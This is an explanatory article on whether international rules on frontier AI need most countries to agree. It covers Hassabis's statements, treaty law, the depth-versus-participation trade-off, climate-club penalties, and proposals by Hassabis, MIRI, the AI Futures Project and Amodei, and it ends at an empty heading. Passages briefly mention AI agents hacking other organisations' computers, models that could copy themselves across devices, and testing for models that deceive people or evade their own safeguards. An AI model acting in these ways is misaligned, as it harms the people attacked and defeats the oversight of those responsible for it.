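# Whether international AI rules need most countries to agree, and why agreement is as hard as on climate

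## What counts as an international rule on AI

International rules on advanced artificial intelligence are limits, shared by more than one country, on how companies and governments build, test and release the most capable AI systems. The question is whether most countries must adopt these rules before they do any good and, if so, whether that many governments can agree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was sure that most countries must adopt them but doubted that they could agree when he spoke to Axios for *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Other people reject one or both of these views. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words to mean different things. A "rule" may be a treaty or a paragraph in a press release, and "agreement" may mean 190 signatures or the consent of a few governments.

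### The models in question

Most proposals target frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions about chemistry, while a narrow model does only one, such as playing chess. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability and training computation, along with the view that the term is hype. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the British government's technology department, uses the loose description "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

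A treaty would need a more precise definition, because a company has to know whether its next model falls under it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That threshold rises as more advanced models are released, so a model covered last year may not be covered this year, even though it is no safer. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). An inspector can check that number, at least in principle. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold that fits this year's models will miss some dangerous ones later. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance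 2026* (2026) sets no threshold and treats the boundary as shifting with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that a model has in use.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Nearly every proposal mentions compute because chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and install.

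A trained model is far less tangible, since it consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models. People often call them "open source", although the release usually leaves out the training data and the software that produced the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A rule on open weights therefore has to apply before publication, and a treaty comes too late for any model whose weights were published before the company's government joined.

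### What a rule could require

The lightest duty under discussion is to report incidents. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into another company's servers. Its developer would have to tell a national authority within, say, three days, and the authority would pass the report to the other member states.

A rule that requires testing before release is more demanding. A developer might have to hand over each finished model for a month to a public body such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff would test whether the model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus.

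A limit on dangerous capabilities specifies what must happen if testers find them in a model. It is an example of what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, which requires some action once a stated condition is met. For instance, if a model can take over a power grid's control system without human help, its developer may neither sell access to it nor publish its weights.

A pause in training applies earlier than a testing rule and does not require a test of the model. The members might forbid every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a year, regardless of what the resulting models could do. Such a rule is easy to write, but obeying it is very expensive because the developer gives up a whole model, rather than the few weeks of sales it would lose under a testing rule.

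### Who takes on the duty

A rule with any of these contents can be a norm, a technical standard, a voluntary commitment or a binding agreement, and its form determines who has which obligations.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that needs no signed agreement. For years, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to keep humans in control of the use of force. To the extent that governments expect this of one another, it is a norm, and a state that ignores it loses standing even though it has broken no law. A technical standard is a written specification, for example of how testers should measure a model's skill at hacking. Engineers from companies and standards bodies usually draft it, and it isn't binding until a law, treaty or contract refers to it.

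A voluntary commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty, and it covers only those who make it. Companies made the Seoul commitments, so governments and the companies that did not sign have promised nothing under them. When governments sign a declaration at an AI summit, the promise is theirs and does not extend to companies.

A binding agreement creates duties under international law, and it is usually a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, defines one as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title is therefore a poor guide to its status, since treaties may be called "protocols" or "accords", and a document called an "agreement" may not be a treaty.

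A treaty binds the states that join it. A developer would generally have no duties under a treaty on AI testing until its own government passed a law to carry the treaty out. If the legislature refused to pass it, the state would still be in breach, because a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

Governments are slow to turn promises into binding obligations. At United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2026, scores of countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A treaty can also be legally binding without requiring much. Twenty-nine countries have signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body with headquarters in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in July in *World AI Cooperation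 Organization founded in Shanghai*. Joining such a treaty has legal effect, but it need not oblige a state to test or withhold any AI model.

### Consent and withdrawal

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because there is no world government to impose it on the others. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Consent that one state extracts from another by unlawful force, or the threat of it, is void. A treaty rule can also bind countries that never signed if it becomes customary law, which consists of the rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires them to. But custom normally requires consistent practice by many states, and it is hard to point to any rule on frontier models that meets this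 standard.

A state often consents to a treaty in two steps. Its negotiators sign the text, and the state later becomes a party by ratifying it. The drafters decide how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. They can require two, fifty, or those of specific countries. If the text does not specify, every negotiating state must consent. The law of treaties therefore does not require most countries to agree about AI. If most of them must, the reason has to be the technology or how countries compete over it.

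A majority of countries cannot bind the rest. Campaigners in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that most countries supported work towards a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but that military powers, including Russia and the United States, had blocked stronger language.

States can also leave treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls clauses that allow withdrawal "pervasive", and a state that uses such a clause has to follow its terms. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Governments join treaties far more often than they quit them, but for AI the length of the notice may matter more than how often states leave. Developers now release new frontier models several times a year, so a state that has to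 wait twelve months stays bound through more than one generation of them, whereas a month's notice would constrain it very little.

A country may also suspend its obligations under a treaty after another party's serious breach, if such a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties. A treaty to pause AI training would probably qualify. If one member started a forbidden training run, each of the others would then have a legal ground for starting its own.

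### Participation, depth and compliance

Participation is how many of the relevant countries join an agreement. Depth is how much the agreement changes what its members would otherwise do. Compliance is whether members do what they agreed to do. An effective agreement needs a good deal of all three, but raising one can easily lower another.

In a hypothetical negotiation over frontier models, twenty countries are considering three drafts. Developers of these models work in only four of the countries.

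| Draft | Duty | Countries that join | Host countries among them | Members that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Publish a yearly report on AI safety | 20 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 |
| B | Hold back each frontier model until another member has tested it | 12 of 20 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 12 |
| C | Stop all training above a compute limit for a year | 6 of 20 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

Every country joins Draft A and complies with it, but it changes nothing if the governments would have published those reports anyway. Draft B changes what developers do, but eight countries refuse to join. Draft C would change the most if everyone obeyed it, but few countries join, and a third of those that join break it.

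Conversely, raising participation can reduce depth or compliance. Suppose the supporters of Draft B add the words "where practicable" to win over the fourth host country. Participation rises, but depth falls because each government now judges for itself what is practicable. Suppose instead that they keep the text and win the country over with a trade deal, but its companies go on releasing untested models. Participation rises to thirteen, and compliance falls to eleven out of thirteen.

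The participation rate also depends on which countries count as "relevant". Draft B's rate is 60 per cent if all twenty do and 75 per cent if only the four hosts do.

The country that stays out of Draft B may be free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Its companies release their models at once and gain customers while their competitors wait for the testers. Its citizens are also somewhat safer because the other three countries' models have been tested. A member can also free ride by signing and then skipping the tests.

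Researchers can test whether depth drives countries away, and environmental treaties provide the most cases. Nearly all countries negotiate about global warming under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, use the UNFCCC as an example of a treaty with minor obligations, chiefly reporting and review. They contrast it with the Kyoto Protocol, which gave a specific group of countries numerical targets for cutting emissions by a set year. Scholars usually expect shallow treaties like the UNFCCC to attract more members.

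Bernauer and colleagues tested that view on more than 200 global environmental treaties, measuring participation by ratifications. They expected precise obligations, monitoring and enforcement to deter countries from joining. Precise obligations did, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered members financial or technical help, or a procedure for settling disputes, drew more ratifications. They also cite a formal argument by Gilligan from 2004 that depth and participation conflict only when every member has to adopt the same level of policy. An AI agreement could therefore vary its requirements, for instance by asking for testing from countries that host developers and only incident reports from the rest.

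These results are encouraging for anyone who wants inspectors in an AI treaty, but the sample clearly limits what we can conclude from them.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is a drafting error and should be deleted. The section's last paragraph is the following.]

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants inspectors in an AI treaty, but they come from a limited sample, which contains only treaties that negotiators finished. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest problems may never reach negotiations or may end without a treaty. A country that fears inspection can also have the clause removed during the talks, and the treaty is then recorded as one without inspection. A count of ratifications also gives every state the same weight, so it would show that Draft B had twelve members but not that one of the four host countries was missing.

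## The case that most countries must agree

### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis spoke to Axios during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that rules on AI "only work when most nations agree", but in his direct quotes he did not say how many countries must agree. He said that cooperation "seems to be very difficult for the world to do" and added, "Just look at climate." He said rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing".

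He was DeepMind's chief executive at the time but stepped down in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He is now the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

Hassabis had earlier compared AI with climate to argue for starting early. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that AI risk deserved to be taken as seriously as the climate crisis, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He said countries had taken too long to respond to climate change and the world could not risk the same delay with AI. He wanted to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science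 for governments. He also hoped for counterparts to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the time of the Paris summit, he was using the climate comparison to explain his doubt that countries would succeed at all.

In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis was even more pessimistic about climate. He did not expect collective action to happen quickly enough, and he thought new technology, including AI, would have to solve the problem instead. Technology seems less likely to make up for failed diplomacy on AI, because AI is what governments want to restrain. A cheap and reliable method of controlling powerful models would help, because companies might adopt it without a treaty. Hassabis said that control might prove easier than people expected, but also that nobody yet knew enough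 to quantify the risk.

At the SXSW festival in London in June 2025, he gave another reason for cooperation. The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* reports that he said "many, many countries" were researching AI or building and hosting data centres.

His strongest statement came at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies would pause too. He said "I think so", according to the journalist Robert Wright's transcript in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But he added that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Wright pointed out that supporting a pause on Chang's condition was easy to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree.

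Later in 2026 Hassabis talked more about institutions than about how many countries had to join them. At an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, he described recent hacking by AI agents as "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026). He said the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body that certified AI systems in proportion to their risks and updated its tests quickly as the technology changed. At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement on 1 December, Beijing time, and wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential and that he looked forward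 to working with governments, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Hassabis can hold this view and still support some action before most countries agree. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that in July 2026 he proposed a testing body led by the United States as a "starting point" for international standards. His position seems to depend on the rule, since he thinks one country can begin testing models but a pause is useless unless everyone accepts it.

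### The argument step by step

AI can do harm across borders. An AI agent running in one country can break into a hospital's computers in another, whose government has no authority over the agent's developer.

People can also use an AI system almost anywhere, no matter where its developer built it. A company can sell access over the internet or publish the model's weights. A government might block a foreign company's website, but it would struggle to stop people from copying a file of weights. Hassabis told Perrigo that once a model is open source, "the whole world can use it for anything". Some models may eventually spread without anyone choosing to release them. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves across home devices without large data centres, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind pide estándares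 internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026).

Countries that practise restraint can lose their lead as well as some sales. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Hassabis described roughly that gap at Davos, according to an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). If the United States holds every new model for thirty days of testing, its companies can keep developing the next one in the meantime, so their lead falls only once, from six months to about five. If they stop development for a year and their rivals carry on at the same pace, they end up six months behind. The rivals might slow down with nobody to follow, since Hassabis also said that Chinese companies had yet to innovate beyond the frontier, but few governments would want to rely on that.

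Countries outside the agreement can free ride, and every customer their companies win raises the cost of the rule for members. Those companies can also release what the members withhold, which may make the rule useless. If the members hold back a model that can help design a virus, and a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable one, the members have given up the use of their model without gaining protection. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the country that does least.

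Finally, whether a government should join depends on how likely it thinks the others are to comply. Suppose it gives up 1 unit by joining and receives 4 if every country that matters complies, itself included, but nothing if even one does not. It should join only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that all the others will comply. If it thinks each of *n* other countries is 90 per cent likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them will is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 73 per cent for three countries, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. The government should therefore join if success depends on ten others and refuse if it depends on twenty. Modest doubt about each of the others can be enough to keep a government out, even if no country is planning to cheat.

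In practice, each government's decision would depend partly on what others did. If the United States and China both joined, other governments would probably become more confident, but if either left, they could all lose trust at once.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that partial compliance is worth nothing. That is plausible when members withhold a dangerous capability that an outsider can publish, but much less plausible when a rule makes developers more careful. If four developers each have a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 15 per cent. If three of them adopt a security rule that halves their own risk, that chance drops below 10 per cent. It drops to about 8 per cent if the fourth joins, so most of the benefit comes from the first three. The argument is therefore strong for a pause or a ban on releasing certain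 models, but much weaker for security standards and incident reports.

### Which countries "most" refers to

The best reason to want countries without frontier developers to sign a treaty on frontier models is that AI work can move. As Hassabis noted in London, many countries host data centres, and a company that disliked the rules at home might train its next model in a country that had not joined. Wide membership would leave it fewer places to go. But if "most nations" means most states by number, 97 of the United Nations' 193 members would be enough, and a treaty signed only by 97 countries without frontier developers would cover no frontier developers.

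The phrase could also mean the countries with most of the capacity to build frontier models. This condition might be easy to meet. If American companies had 60 per cent of the relevant computing power and Chinese companies had 25 per cent, the United States could satisfy it alone. An American security rule would then cover most frontier development and could prevent many accidents, but an American ban on releasing a dangerous capability would still fail if a Chinese company released it six months later.

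"Most countries" could also mean every state that has the capacity. The step-by-step argument depends on this meaning, because one capable outsider is enough to release what the others withhold. Such an agreement requires far fewer signatures than a majority of the United Nations, but any capable country can wreck it by refusing. The number of capable countries also grows as training gets cheaper and, for some risks, as open-weight models spread, since a group that could never train a frontier model may be able to alter one.

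Hassabis's remark that a pause by "even the West" would be no use best fits this third meaning, because China is the obvious capable country outside the West. He can hardly have meant that every government must consent, since he told Perrigo that one of the big challenges was keeping powerful AI from bad actors, including "rogue nations". Rules meant to keep the technology from a country can't depend on that country's approval.

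Taken literally, agreement by "most nations" is neither necessary nor sufficient. A ban on releasing dangerous models might work without a hundred governments, but a single government could also make it fail.

### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Some people want most countries to agree on AI rules whether or not a smaller group could make the rules work. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has long argued that a few countries and companies should not decide the future of AI for everyone else. In 2024, an advisory body he appointed looked at seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

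The strongest case for requiring most countries to agree starts from the principle that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. AI will affect people everywhere, and most of them live in countries without a frontier developer. If the few countries that have one write the rules alone, they will decide which risks count and who bears the burden of reducing them. For example, they might ban the release of open-weight models to stop terrorists from using them. The ban could be sensible, but it might force a hospital in Malawi to pay a foreign company for a model it could have run on its own machines. These countries might also test models only in English and Mandarin and miss failures that appear in Swahili. Including more countries would make such oversights less likely, so the rules could be better as well as fairer.

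Hassabis came close to this principle in Paris when he told Axios that he wanted "the people that are being affected to have a say" in how companies deploy AI. But he was talking about including more kinds of people in those decisions, not about giving every state a vote.

China objects to closed groupings on similar grounds. In mid-2026 it called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro. Under a scheme run from Washington, a Chinese developer might have to hand an unreleased model to testers who work with American national-security agencies. The testers would learn the model's weaknesses before customers did, and Chinese officials would have had no part in writing the tests. ITPro saw no clear reason why foreign companies would submit to this, apart from access to the American market. China would also gain influence in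 an organisation where every country had a seat, but its complaint about a rival's inspectors can still be fair.

These arguments support giving more countries a voice, but they do not show that rules must wait until most countries agree. The principle concerns people, and states are a rough substitute for them. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Some governments also silence the citizens they claim to represent. A small group of countries could consult others, publish its tests and let any country join later on equal terms. Waiting also harms people in countries without developers, because they are exposed to unsafe models for as long as no rules exist.

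### The lowest common denominator

A common objection to seeking wide agreement is that it produces weak rules. Suppose five governments are negotiating how long developers must hold back a new model for testing, and the longest holds they will accept are 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 days. If all five must consent, there will be no hold. Without the most reluctant government, the other four can agree on 10 days, and the three most willing can agree on 30. Adding a country can never lengthen the longest hold that everyone accepts, and it will often shorten it.

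Supporters of wide agreement can reply that the treaty only needs to set minimum standards, which is what Hassabis asked the world to agree on. A country that wants a ninety-day hold could keep it under a treaty that requires only ten days. In a weakest-link problem, raising the minimum also does the most good. Another month of testing in the most careful country achieves little if a company in the least careful one releases a similar model untested. The members could raise the minimum later, once they had some experience with the tests and with one another.

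This reply works only if the floor is above zero. In the example, someone still has to persuade the most reluctant government to accept any hold at all, perhaps by offering technical help or better terms of trade. A few willing countries could also write a demanding text and then try to persuade the rest to join, instead of letting every government weaken it during drafting.

A weak text also does not guarantee wide agreement among the countries that matter. Axios reported that critics had already attacked the Paris summit's statement for lacking enforceable commitments, yet the United States and Britain still refused to sign it.

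## The case that a few countries can start

Other people think a small group of countries, or even one country with a large market, can make rules that later spread. Most of them accept that AI can do harm across borders and that a careless outsider can endanger everyone, but they don't think governments have to wait for wide agreement before acting. Hassabis, who doubted in 2025 that countries could agree, has since proposed that one of them go first.

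### An American standards body

Hassabis set out his plan in a personal essay in July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create a standards body for frontier models, patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would probably pay most of the new body's costs, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

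The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and treat any model scoring above certain thresholds as frontier-class. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get around its own safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis said this requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country. Weaker models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

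In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of 2026. He thought that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and perhaps biological and nuclear ones.

The plan doesn't settle how it would be financed, whether laboratories could refuse access to their models, or how much of the findings officials would have to classify, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Classification matters especially to other countries, because if American officials keep a test result secret, the French or Indian government can't see why a model passed and has to take its safety on trust.

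He still wanted wide agreement and saw the American body as the way to reach it, so the plan does not reverse the view he gave Axios in 2025. He called the American effort "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards on Frontier AI" and hoped it would "spur the international community to reach a consensus".

American tests would also protect people elsewhere who use the same models. The slowdown is harder to reconcile with his remark at Davos that a pause by the West alone would be useless. An American body could keep a Chinese laboratory's models off the American market, but the laboratory could still train them and sell them everywhere else.

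### Access to a large market

Hassabis's plan would reach foreign companies because they want American customers. The European Union already uses its market this way. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when people in the EU use the output of a foreign company's system. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer in California or Hangzhou takes on these duties when it puts such a model on the European market, without any agreement from the United States or China.

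European rules can also change what companies do outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. It then has a reason to lobby its own government for similar rules, so that competitors at home face the same costs. Bradford thinks the effect requires a large market, capable regulators and a willingness to set strict rules. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be impractical for companies to split their production between markets.

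For frontier models, a lot depends on that last condition. Training is so expensive that a company will probably train one model for the whole world. If a European rule makes it train that model more carefully, users in Brazil benefit too. But a company can also cheaply add a filter for European users only, or exclude Europe altogether. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Rules that change how companies build models are therefore more likely to spread than rules that change how they sell them.

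Companies will also follow a rule to keep access to a market only if complying costs them less than the market is worth. Suppose a company expects to earn 10 billion dollars from a new model, 2 billion of it in the EU. It would accept tests that cost 300 million dollars to keep its European customers, but it would not give up a year's sales everywhere. A large market can therefore get companies to accept testing much more easily than a pause, and it has little influence over a model that a company or an army never offers for sale. The AI Act exempts purely military systems and most research done before a product reaches the market.

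Countries with smaller markets could combine them, as Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could admit only companies whose models had gone through mandatory testing and independent audits. This would start with countries that have customers, and LaForge and Orr hope it would push the United States and China towards stronger safeguards. However, a company might serve these countries late or not at all, and their citizens may then blame the rule.

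### Certifying whole countries

Under a market rule, regulators have to deal with every foreign company separately. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that regulators deal with foreign governments instead. Member states would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards, which each government would write into its own law. Each government would also supervise its own developers. The organisation would audit each government and certify the country if it had the right laws and enforced them. The auditors would not have to test every model themselves.

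The other members would penalise an uncertified country by banning imports of goods with that country's AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell it the specialised chips it needs for AI. Trager and colleagues borrowed from existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee air safety. The United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall below that organisation's standards, so a government that neglects safety hurts its own airlines.

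The output of an AI model is much harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane. If a furniture maker in a certified country designs a chair with a chatbot from an uncertified country, a customs officer can't tell by inspecting the chair. The ban would work better against companies that openly sell access to AI. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a country could pass its audit while its army trained any model it wanted.

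It is also unclear whether anyone would fail a powerful country. If the auditors found American enforcement too weak, the other members would have to shut out American AI, on which many of their companies depend. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a version that avoids this problem by putting the United States in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an American-led international forum to certify countries as well as companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Such a forum might be quicker to set up, but other governments would have less reason to believe that it judged American companies by the same standards as others.

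### How large the penalty has to be

The economist William Nordhaus studied such penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his proposed club, every member keeps its domestic price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at or above a common target. Members also put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into making them. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than the carbon price would, after counting what it gains from its own emission cuts.

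Suppose joining would cost a country 3 billion dollars a year on balance, it exports goods worth 100 billion a year to members, and each percentage point of tariff costs it about 1 billion. It stays out if the tariff is 2 per cent and joins if it is 4 per cent. Once it joins, the remaining outsiders face the tariff in one more market and have a stronger reason to join too. A small club could therefore grow into a large one, provided its first members import enough for the tariff to cost outsiders more than joining would.

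Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions, with target carbon prices of 12.50, 25, 50 and 100 dollars a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At 100 dollars, far fewer joined even with the highest tariffs, because paying the tariff cost less than cutting emissions. Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and he wanted governments to change trade law to forbid retaliation.

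The simulation is encouraging for a modest AI rule. A thirty-day test costs a developer little, so a small trade penalty might be enough to make its government join. A pause is more like the 100-dollar carbon price, because the United States and China would have to give up a great deal. Most other countries have no frontier developer and would give up almost nothing, so nearly any penalty would bring them in. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Donald Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and a president who believes that will not give up the lead to avoid a 5 per cent tariff. A club could therefore recruit more than a hundred countries and still lack the United States or China, both of which it needs.

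### Starting with the United States and China

If no penalty is likely to bring in the United States or China, a pause may have to start with both of them. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders think advanced AI could kill everyone, published a draft treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that could take decades.

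They agree with Hassabis that a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Their plan therefore starts with an agreement between the two governments, which would leave time to recruit the others.

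The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power over AI development, although Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect most countries to join after understanding the danger and seeing the two strongest AI powers on the same side. Members could offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could sanction governments that still refused and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

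The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because training methods keep improving. But a low limit also affects many more developers in more countries, so more governments would have something to lose by joining. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

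The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a similar start in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls "Plan A". In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each side take its time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

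Plan A would later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That includes countries that make important equipment but don't train frontier models. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and could check what the others were doing.

The plan also gives its first two members some insurance. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal began. Each could give the other a kill switch, or they could build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Neither government could then use the years of the agreement to prepare a sprint. But each would have to give its main rival the power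 to wreck some of its most valuable property, and it is hard to imagine Congress or the Chinese party leadership accepting that easily.

### Starting with the democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democratic countries to move before any deal with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which would not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators employee-like access to work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law restricts such cooperation. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate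 with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei would bring in American companies through regulation and China in stages. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier companies, because that covers the unwilling ones too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. China could accept the first level even if it rejected the last.

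*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, called on Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to pace frontier AI development generally. It also called for speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the limits would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

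This wait would set a company back more than a testing hold of the same length, because it slows work on the next model. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. A company that works without it for 75 days loses about 37 days of progress, or about 75 days a year if it produces two such models a year. A six-month lead over a rival that did not slow down would then last about two and a half years. The lead would last longer if new models sped up research less, and much less time if they sped it up more and the company produced them more often.

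Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether two or three years would be enough. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. Nobody knows how long the safety research will take, so neither can settle the point. But Amodei's plan leaves less room for error, and he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

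### Why China would go along

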